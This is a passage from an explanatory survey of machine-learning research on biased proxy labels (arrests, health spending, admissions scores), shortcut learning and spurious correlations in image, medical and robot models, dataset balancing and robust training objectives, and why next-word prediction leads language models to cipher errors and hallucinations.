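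The equation also shows why more features help when the label errors are pure noise. If Y is Y* plus an error that is independent of all the features, the average label differs from the average target only by a constant. C then equals G and the right-hand side becomes −G, so any reduction in the error for the label reduces the error for the target by the same amount.

### Arrests as a proxy for offending

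Judges in many US courts see risk scores when they decide whether to detain someone before trial. They want to know how likely the person is to commit a crime, but the models behind the scores learn from arrests or convictions. The gap between arrests and offences varies from place to place. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Speeding is unusual in having something close to a gold label. Another study they cite estimated actual speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the chance of a ticket still varied between neighbourhoods.

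An invented example shows how the neighbourhood can mislead a model. Police detect half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. People in both commit six offences a year on average. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, were each arrested twice in the past year. The person under heavier policing probably committed about four offences and the other about eight. If each person's offending next year is halfway between their past level and the average of six, the forecast is five offences for the person under heavier policing and seven for the other.

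The person who offends less is arrested more. Five offences with a detection rate of one half lead to 2.5 arrests on average, while seven offences with a rate of one quarter lead to 1.75. A model that uses the neighbourhood predicts these arrests correctly and therefore ranks the person who offends less as the greater risk. A model that uses only the two past arrests gives both people the same score. It predicts arrests less precisely, but it does not rank the person who offends less as the greater risk.

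Zanger-Tishler and colleagues modelled this situation mathematically, with every variable having an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Neighbourhood policing and a person's offending each raise arrests with a strength of 0.4. The parts of past and future offending that the neighbourhood does not explain are also linked with a strength of 0.4. The relation between neighbourhood and offending is given by β.

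If β is zero, their equations imply that adding the neighbourhood to past arrests lowers the average squared error for future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, but raises it for future offending from 0.98 to 1.14. Predicting the average for everybody would give an error of 1, so the model that includes the neighbourhood predicts offending less accurately than the average does.

The opposite-signs condition holds only while β is below about 0.09. But including the neighbourhood still does harm until β reaches about 0.38, because its relation to offending is too weak compared with its relation to arrests. Above about 0.38, including it helps.

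Mikhaeil and colleagues showed that nobody can estimate β from the arrest records. A developer can calculate how neighbourhood relates to arrests, but has to make an assumption about offending before deciding whether to include neighbourhood as a predictor.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this dependence with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted new arrests from age and number of past arrests. The other also knew whether the arrest had taken place in a heavily policed district. Since the county had no records of undetected crime, the researchers simulated future offending with the formula

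log-odds of a new offence = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

Z is 1 in a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere, and ρ is the unknown relation between district and offending among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43 percent chance of a new offence outside such a district. Inside one, the chance is 21 percent if ρ is −1 and 67 percent if ρ is 1. The model without district was better at telling future offenders from others when ρ was negative, while the model with district was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The exercise shows which assumption about ρ would justify including or omitting district, but it provides no evidence about how much crime any district has.

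### Fewer features in health data

Spending algorithms are easier to test because records of illness exist. Obermeyer and colleagues could not release their patients' records, so they published synthetic data with roughly the same statistical relations between variables. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used these data to train two models to predict future spending. The full model used 150 features, including past spending, age, sex and race. The simple model used 128, all measures of current health.

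The researchers then counted how many of each model's highest-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model found more patients with that many diseases however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients. Leaving out the group and past spending helped in the same way in the invented clinic.

The simple model still learned from spending, so this is a partial correction without a new label. It works because current illness is strongly related to both future spending and future illness, while past spending also reflects how easily a patient gets care. To see this, a developer needs to know something about how the label came about. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting labels for the real target from a subset of cases, even if there are too few to train a model. The developer can then check which features help,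 so a small set of these labels may be useful for choosing inputs as well as correcting outputs.

### Choosing features with a rubric

A developer can use the theorem to decide when to remove a feature, but not to identify which features to suspect. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, instead include only information that experts consider relevant. They tested this approach on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the target.

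To create biased labels, they raised men's scores and lowered women's by random amounts averaging b points. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the bias gave men an average advantage of 0 to 5 points over women. They then trained models on the biased scores and examined which applicants ended up in the top 20 percent.

The usual way to prepare such documents for a model is to convert them into embeddings, which retain a great deal of information, including some that nobody asked for. Gender did not appear as a feature, but a model could tell from the embeddings which of two applicants was the woman 99.6 percent of the time. To measure bias, Isley and colleagues edited each application to make the applicant appear male or female and compared the predicted scores. They derived the expected difference, in points, between the male and female versions:

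bias = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The factor 0.912 is how much the edits changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. With b = 1, men gained about 1.15 points just by appearing male. With b = 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20 percent.

The −0.67 means the model favoured women even when trained on the original scores. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualities, such as details of past academic performance, and that the model used gender as a substitute for them. They say the same mechanism might explain why a hiring algorithm at Amazon penalised CVs containing the word "women's", a result most people blame on biased past decisions. Correct labels therefore do not guarantee equal treatment if the features leave out something important.

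The researchers replaced names, pronouns and other signs of gender in the documents, but this only partly worked, as a model could still identify the woman in 81 percent of pairs. They therefore worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of recommendations. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on these measures, and the researchers used the scores instead of the embeddings.

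A model trained on the rubric scores showed almost no bias between the male and female versions of an application. Of the methods tested, it selected the group with the highest original scores and the most even balance of men and women at every level of injected bias. Adding the embeddings back to the rubric improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original ones, as the theorem would suggest.

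The test suited the method well because the admissions officers based their scores almost entirely on information in the rubric, and the injected bias depended only on gender. In other settings, experts may find it harder to list what matters, or some of the bias may already be in the materials, such as in letters that praise women less strongly.

A rubric also cannot prevent bias in past scores from distorting the weights a model gives to legitimate qualities. In an example from Isley and colleagues, if women do more public service and past evaluators scored women unfairly low, a model will learn to give public service too little weight, even though it never sees the applicant's gender.

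## Does larger and more varied data remove spurious correlations?

The admissions model could use gender because the biased scores made gender informative. A model can also rely on an irrelevant feature when every label is correct, as with the tomatoes that the grower photographed at different times of day. Better data should be most likely to help in such cases, because the labels need no repair.

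### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a model learns to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs: 490 of cows on grass, 10 of cows on sand, 490 of camels on sand and 10 of camels on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right for 980 of them. A rule based on the animal's outline could be right for all of them, but colour is easier to extract than outline. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) cites earlier findings that a network's choice of features depends both on how well a feature predicts the labels and on how easy it is to extract. Training therefore tends to find the background rule first. After that, the model gets only 20 photographs wrong, and a large network can memorise those without learning the outline rule.

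More photographs in the same proportions can help. A set of 100,000 photographs would include 2,000 exceptions, which are harder to memorise, so the model is more likely to learn the outline. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, found a similar pattern in Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures. In its training data, 95 percent of waterbirds appear against water and 95 percent of landbirds against land. When the researchers trained on smaller and smaller random samples, average accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell substantially. If there are no exceptions, as with the tomatoes, more photographs of the same kind do not help.

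In real photographs, the outline is sometimes hard to make out. Suppose the model reads it correctly 90 percent of the time, whatever the background. On sand, it then reads "cow" for 9 of the 10 cows and 49 of the 490 camels. The animal is a camel in 49 of these 58 cases, so the best prediction is "camel". With 100,000 photographs in the same proportions, the counts become 900 and 4,900, and the best prediction stays the same. But adding just 90 cows on sand and 90 camels on grass to the original thousand would change it to "cow", because the model would then read "cow" for 90 cows on sand and still only 49 camels.

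A model that follows the background is right on 98 percent of photographs like the original ones, while one that follows the outline is right on only 90 percent. But the first model gets every cow on sand wrong, while the second is right 90 percent of the time in all four groups. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model is least accurate. Which model is better depends on where people will use it.

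### What made image-and-text models robust

The best-known evidence that varied data helps comes from CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. Image models usually become less accurate when tested on images that differ from their training data. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a remake of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP models lose about 6.

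CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness:

- the size of the training set
- the distribution of the training images, meaning what kinds of pictures it contains and how often
- the use of text during training
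- the use of text prompts at test time, when CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog"
- the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for representing matching pairs similarly and other pairs differently

Models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually also more accurate on altered pictures. To account for this, the researchers measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the altered pictures minus the accuracy expected from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score. If ImageNet-trained models that score 70 percent on ImageNet typically score 58 percent on the altered pictures, a model that scores 70 percent on ImageNet and 64 percent on the altered pictures has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

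Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size because, in earlier experiments, training on random subsets changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. To test the role of text, they recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels of the same photographs, and the caption-trained model was no more robust. They then took nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They trained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it with class labels found by searching the captions for class names. This network was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same photographs.

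Over a hundred variations of the prompts improved effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive methods applied to ImageNet gave little or no robustness. Only changing the training images made a large difference. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of the web images, although they compared whole datasets rather than varying diversity alone. Their result supports a specific form of the data-centred view, since models became more robust with different pictures rather than with more pictures of the same kind.

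Several of their tests used sketches or artistic versions of objects, which reveal little about any particular shortcut. CLIP did less well when the background conflicted with the object. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88 percent of waterbirds on water but only 70 percent on land. A related model trained on 12 million pairs, about 3 percent as many, was less sensitive to the background. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more resistant to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger versions more resistant than smaller ones. However, CLIP did worse than those classifiers when a word had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing.

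CounterAnimal, a test described in *SwordBench* (2026), compares photographs of 45 kinds of animal in their usual surroundings with photographs of them in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that lower accuracy in tests of this type does not prove that a model relies on backgrounds, because the model may be confusing similar classes.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 194 public models, with training sets from 13 million to 12.8 billion samples, on ImageNet and on two tasks with known shortcuts. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities as blonde or not, and the shortcut is gender. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the shortcuts are the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic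 light or a cow. The table shows how closely the ranking of models by size, or by amount of training data, matched their ranking by performance. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters in the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

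Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 0.6 points lower on the worst CelebA group and 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group. The UrbanCars results varied widely, and the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Larger models therefore do not reliably resist shortcuts, even though they are more accurate overall.

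Data quality mattered as well as quantity. Models trained on a curated dataset of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7 percent accuracy in the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on 2.5 billion unfiltered pairs. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the two averages cover different models, so design differences may explain part of it. When they held the design constant, larger and curated datasets still tended to give better results. The curators had filtered for good matches between image and text, not for unusual backgrounds, so general improvements in data can apparently weaken a shortcut that nobody has targeted. Curation did not remove the shortcut, since models trained on the curated data still misclassified about one car in five in the worst group.

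### Combining data from several sources

Developers who want more varied data often add a second source. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with chest X-rays from four public datasets, which they treated as four hospitals. They trained one network to detect a disease using one hospital's X-rays, and another using those X-rays plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on new X-rays from the two hospitals and measured accuracy separately for the sick and healthy patients of each. In 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diseases, adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy, meaning the lowest accuracy among these four groups, even though it made the training set more similar to the test set.

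They say this happens because diseases are more common in some hospitals' data than in others. Pneumonia appears in 6.8 percent of the X-rays in one dataset and 1.3 percent in another. In the combined data, the odds of pneumonia are about five and a half times as high for an X-ray from the first hospital as for one from the second, although neither hospital's own data contained this correlation. Networks can easily exploit it because scanners and procedures leave traces throughout the image. A network given only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of an X-ray could identify its source among the four hospitals 73 percent of the time.

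A network that uses the hospital as a shortcut should become more accurate for sick patients from the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients from the other, and less accurate for everybody else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 combinations that got worse. Their measure may still exaggerate the role of the shortcut. Median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16 percent, and a network that rarely sees a disease may call almost everybody healthy. Adding a hospital where the disease is rare could strengthen that tendency without any shortcut, and for most diseases such hospitals did the most harm. Zech and colleagues had earlier found that combining two hospitals raised average accuracy. This is compatible with Compton's result, because a shortcut can raise accuracy for most patients and lower it for a few.

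The same problem occurs on a larger scale in robotics. The Open X-Embodiment dataset contains over a million recordings of robots at work, but it consists of many separate collections, each with few tasks, scenes and camera positions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three models trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel in a simulation. All three went to pick up a coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different collection from the spoon task. They had apparently learned to choose the task from the scene's appearance rather than from the instruction.

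Xing and colleagues give a formula for how strongly two such collections link the task to the camera position. It assumes that the collections are equally large, share no tasks or positions, and pair tasks with positions independently within each collection. On a scale from 0 to 1,

strength of the link = 4 / (C + 4)

C measures variety as the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and the camera positions in each collection. If each collection has one task and one position, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the position reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the link falls to one third. Adding variety within each collection never brings the link to zero, because the position still reveals which collection a recording belongs to. The link does fall to zero if the collections share all their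 tasks and positions in the same proportions.

More varied data can make a model worse if each variation appears with only one task. In one simulation, researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. The model's success rate on new combinations of task and position fell to zero.

They also trained a real robot arm to handle two objects, filming each from a different position. When they swapped the positions, the robot succeeded only 20 percent of the time. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions raised the success rate to 75 percent, even though the training data still contained neither of the swapped combinations. Generating artificial views of the existing recordings from the other position raised it from 20 to 55 percent. The real-world experiments were small, but they suggest that developers do not need to record every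 combination. It may be enough to add cases in which the task and the camera position vary separately.

### The dispute over balancing

Compton and colleagues also tried to remove the link between hospital and disease by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was less common, until the disease was equally common in both. In 45 of the 47 combinations where adding a hospital had done harm, balancing the data this way gave better results than combining it unbalanced, but it beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Among the 61 combinations where adding a hospital had helped, balancing reduced worst-group accuracy in 26, probably because it discarded useful X-rays.

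When the researchers kept all the training sets the same size, balanced data from two hospitals did worse than data from one in 16 percent of combinations, compared with 27 percent before. Most of the evidence here favours balancing, provided the developer has enough data. Compton and colleagues use earlier theory to explain why balancing can still fail. Equal disease rates remove the overall link between hospital and disease, but a link can remain among X-rays that look alike. For example, if either a disease or a particular scanner can cause a faint shadow, information about the scanner still helps a network predict whether the disease is present.

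Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue more generally, in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, that balancing every combination of words in a language dataset, up to the length of the longest text, removes all information about the labels. Suppose a model learns to recognise positive and negative phrases from four examples, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the label. But the model can memorise pairs of words, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". A developer could balance the pairs too by adding each phrase again with the opposite label, but then every phrase would have both labels and the model could learn nothing from them.

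Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that many correlations are worth keeping. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume that they are. A model trained on data without this correlation would lack a sensible default. They would rather give models more context and let them ask for clarification or decline to answer when the context is insufficient.

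Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument shows that no automatic procedure can balance everything and still preserve the right rule. It applies less to balancing one known shortcut. Making pneumonia equally common in two hospitals, for example, does not remove the relation between pneumonia and shadows on the lungs. But somebody has to know that the hospital is irrelevant and the shadow is not, which cannot be learned from the correlations alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve performance on new data.

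Chou and Hoang found a case in which balanced data gave the worst results. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in the training data. A run counted as successful if the model at some point correctly answered all 2,048 test questions on which the shortcut fails. The table shows how many of 30 runs succeeded for each of two models.

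| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 | 0 |
| 70 percent | 2 | 13 |
| 90 percent | 0 | 23 |

Chou and Hoang suggest that once a model has learned the shortcut, it makes almost no errors on most examples, so those examples stop influencing training and the exceptions drive most of the remaining change. When the shortcut gave the right answer for 90 percent of the training examples, the exceptions had on average about 17 times as much influence on the two-layer model as the other examples by the end of training. The larger model had room to learn the true rule as well, while the smaller one kept relying on the shortcut.

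In this task the sum always determines the label, so the exceptions show which rule is right at all three proportions, as with cows and camels whose outlines are always clear. The balanced data did not favour a wrong rule, but training failed to find the right one. The result is therefore about how networks learn, and it may not apply to larger networks or natural images. When the numbers ranged only from 0 to 10, the same two-layer model succeeded in every run with balanced data. In another variant, a one-layer model did better than any two-layer model. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 15 of 21 runs that had succeeded later lost the ability. Chou and Hoang did not test balancing methods, so their experiment gives little reason to stop balancing hospital data.

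### Changing the training objective

A developer can also leave the data alone and change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, divides the training cases into groups and minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss. In the photographs of cows and camels, the background rule gets every cow on sand wrong, so Group DRO would push the model towards using the animal's outline. Counting each of the 20 exceptions 49 times would have much the same effect, since all four groups would then carry equal weight. Both methods require a background label for every training photograph. They also can't make up for having only 10 different cows on sand, which a network may still memorise.

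Invariant risk minimisation searches for rules that hold equally well in several environments, such as different hospitals. It needs data from environments in which the spurious relation varies while the causal one stays the same. Suppose 98 percent of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 70 percent in photographs from another. A rule based on the background is less reliable in the second country, while a rule based on the animal's outline is right 90 percent of the time in both. If the proportion of cows on grass were the same in both countries, both rules would be equally stable and the method would have no basis for choosing between them. Some later versions don't need a record of which environment each example came from, but they use prior knowledge of the spurious correlation to divide the data into groups.

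Other methods try to remove the shortcut from the network's internal features. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the irrelevant attribute from these features, and the network learns to make that impossible. Another approach splits the features into two parts, one for the disease and one for the irrelevant attribute, and minimises

classification loss + λ × statistical dependence between the two parts

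where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both approaches need a record of the irrelevant attribute for each training image.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these feature-based methods with rebalancing, which here meant repeating images with rare combinations of label and attribute. They used three tasks, each with one shortcut:

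- telling low from high handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut
- detecting fluid around the lungs in X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut
- detecting drusen, a type of deposit in the eye, with an artificial image distortion as the shortcut

By design, the shortcut gave the right answer on 95 percent of the training images and the wrong answer on 95 percent of the test images. The table shows how often, in percent, a model scored a positive case above a negative one on the test images. Random guessing would give 50.

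| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial training | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Split features, distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Split features, mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure the dependence between the parts. On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and the difference between 84 and 85 is well within the variation between runs. On the eye scans, adding distance correlation to rebalancing improved performance and made the results much more consistent. Mutual information did about as well without rebalancing but took several times as much training.

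Networks with similar scores can also learn different things. A simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the features meant for the lung disease 85 percent of the time after ordinary training, 67 percent after rebalancing, and 54 percent after the combined method. Rebalancing made the shortcut less useful but did not fully remove it from the features.

Müller and Berens did not include Group DRO or invariant risk minimisation in their comparison. They also gave every method except ordinary training a correct record of the one attribute that mattered, which developers often lack. The benefit also depended on how strong the shortcut was. For the digits, no method gained much until the shortcut was right more than 85 percent of the time.

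According to Dharmasiri and colleagues, earlier studies found that simply balancing the groups was competitive with other methods when developers know which group each case belongs to. Group labels are often missing, ambiguous or expensive. The researchers used ten datasets with known spurious correlations to test whether developers could do without these labels by choosing training subsets in other ways, such as favouring examples that are difficult for a model. Some of these subsets contained weaker spurious correlations than the full data, but models trained on them were not reliably more accurate on the group where they performed worst.

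## Can better text correct the errors of next-word prediction?

Language models are an extreme case of training on correct labels. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, they learn to predict the next word of existing text. The label is the word the writer actually used, so it is always an accurate record of the text. But users want something else from the model, such as a true statement or the right result of a calculation.

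### Likely text and true text

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training minimises the average of

loss = −log(probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows)

This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text. Suppose that 70 percent of the sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30 percent with "Sydney". A model that assigns these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives "Canberra" 90 percent is closer to the truth, but its loss is 0.76, so training pushes it back towards 70 percent. More text from the same writers would only make the model's estimate of that 70 percent more exact.

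A developer could have the model always produce the most likely word, which gives the right answer here. But on subjects where most writers are mistaken, the model would give the wrong answer every time. Copied mistakes are also only one way that likely text differs from true text, and better text reduces some of these differences much more than others.

### Predicting a model's errors from its training

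In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that training on next-word prediction, also called autoregression, makes many of a model's errors predictable. They reason that a system that developed for one task and now performs another should show traces of the first. They compare language models to the human spine, which evolved in animals that walked on four legs and often aches in people, who walk on two.

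They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. They also predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has exactly one correct answer. The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

(probability of the input given the output) × (probability of the output)

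In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Only one message fits a given code, so the first factor alone should identify it. But a trained model estimates that factor imperfectly, so other messages still get some probability. Suppose the model estimates that the code fits the correct message nine times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong message is 20 times as common in ordinary text. The wrong message then gets 20/29 of the probability, or 69 percent.

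The researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The table shows its accuracy in percent on common and rare versions of four tasks.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | shift of 3: 76 | shift of 2: 2 |
| Form a word from a list of words | first letters: 76 | second letters: 3 |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32: 33 | 7/5 x + 31: 0 |
| Sort a list of words | alphabetical order: 80 | reverse order: 32 |

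The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for each of the three most common letter shifts in a large collection of web text (1, 3 and 13 places), and fewer than 3 percent for any other shift. Sorting numbers is a useful check because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 was about equally accurate at both (82 and 80 percent).

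With the shift fixed at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of likely sentences but only 13 percent of unlikely ones. The researchers made the unlikely sentences by substituting improbable words and shuffling the word order. Many of GPT-4's wrong answers were more probable text than the right ones. For example, it changed the odd name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others. They used simple prompts, and note that asking a model to work step by step can greatly raise its accuracy. They also had to use public web text as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in that text, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3, which does not fit their account well.

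These errors might disappear with unlimited text. A model that had read enough messages encoded with a shift of 2 could estimate precisely which message fits a code, and it would no longer matter how likely the message was as ordinary text. The errors therefore come partly from a shortage of examples, like the shortage of images of cows on sand. But there is no end to the rare tasks people can ask for, and adding text for one does little for the rest.

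### Reasoning models and rare tasks

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on it. The gap between scores on common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters.

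o1 still did better when the answer was likely. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. Scores near 100 percent can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. When the sentences were less likely, it decoded a cipher that shifts letters by 13 more accurately than one that shifts them by 12. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens for second letters than for first letters, though its accuracy was about the same.

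In a later test, Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave ciphers to GPT-4o, a model without o1's reasoning training. With shifts of 3, 6 and 9, it decoded texts made of English words 100, 80 and 68 percent of the time, but texts made of nonsense words only 28, 40 and 32 percent of the time. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised how some common words look in code. A preference for likely output would produce the same pattern. Each figure is based on 25 texts, so the differences between shifts are uncertain.

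*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on seven-letter strings that are common in text, using all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4o decoded 80 percent of them when prompted to think step by step, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 98.4 percent at its highest effort. o3-mini made about ten errors in 625 attempts, so even if all ten were on the 22 rare shifts, its accuracy on those shifts would be 98 percent. However, single words are easier to decode than the sentences GPT-4 failed on, and the test included no unlikely words, so it doesn't show whether accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is.

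The cipher results therefore suggest that training on a different objective can improve performance on many rare tasks at once, while added text would have to target them one at a time. OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained o1, and it may have changed the training text as well as the objective.

Common associations can still mislead newer models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because text usually connects short distances with walking, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The researchers tested models from four families on similar questions, with web search switched off. On 500 everyday choices, the error rates were 3.6 percent for Gemini, 8.8 for GPT, 16.2 for Claude and 36.4 for DeepSeek. A GPT model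 wrote the scenarios around tempting wrong answers, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use.

In another 2,925 questions, models had to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description. Most of the description fitted both, but one fact ruled one of them out. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent when the models received only the two names. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately, so it is unclear whether text that states those facts more often would help.

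Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the odds of the tempting answer are at least roughly proportional to how much more often its association occurs in the training text. The proof assumes that the question does not shift the balance between the two associations, which comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. They accept that a model may avoid the error if the two cues appeared together in its training data and it learned which one matters. On this account, text about driving short distances to car washes would help in the same way as pictures of cows on sand.

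### Why error-free text can still produce errors

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that models would hallucinate even if their training text contained no errors.

The proof divides all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training text is entirely valid. It then uses the model to judge whether a text is valid. Half of the test cases are valid texts from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A text is judged valid if the model's probability of generating it is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

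Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of all errors. Each of these has a probability above the threshold, so the model must generate them at least a tenth of the time. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects a fifth of the valid texts. If the model is well calibrated, texts below the threshold make up a fifth of its output as well. Valid texts can account for only a little of that fifth, because there are few of them compared with errors and each has a very low probability. Nearly all of it must consist of errors. The model therefore generates errors about 30 percent of the time, which is twice the judge's overall error rate of 15 percent. In general,

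rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − (number of valid texts / number of errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total share of texts above the threshold in the model's output and in the training source. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave these texts too little total probability, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the loss, and training would make that change.

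The result lets us study errors in writing as errors in classification, which have familiar causes. A judge can learn to recognise misspelled words because spelling follows patterns. But a person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a judge that has never read the date cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones.

### Facts that appear only once

For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the training text itself. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N the number of examples, and E the number of possible wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

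rate of generated errors ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, then about a fifth of further mentions from the same source will concern people not in the sample. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for those people too, and will nearly always get them wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but the share of such birthdays indicates how many others it has never seen.

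Suppose the training text contains a million random mentions of birthdays, drawn from a million people who are equally likely to be mentioned. About 37 percent of the people will not appear at all, and about 37 percent of the mentions will be about someone who appears only once. The third term of the bound is still about 12 percentage points at this size, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 24 percent for a calibrated model. With three million mentions, the share of people who never appear falls to 5 percent. In real text, a few famous people take up most of the mentions, so the share falls much more slowly.

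Copying existing documents would not have this effect. Printing every obituary twice brings s down to zero but adds no new birthdays, and the theorem no longer applies because it assumes independent examples. Copies might help a model remember what it has already read. To reduce the number of missing facts, a developer needs new documents about the people the old ones left out.

The claim that error-free text would still produce errors is therefore correct when the text is limited, the facts follow no pattern, and the model is well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that exactly matched an error-free source would make no errors, but that this would take a prohibitive amount of data. To that extent, the errors come from a lack of coverage.

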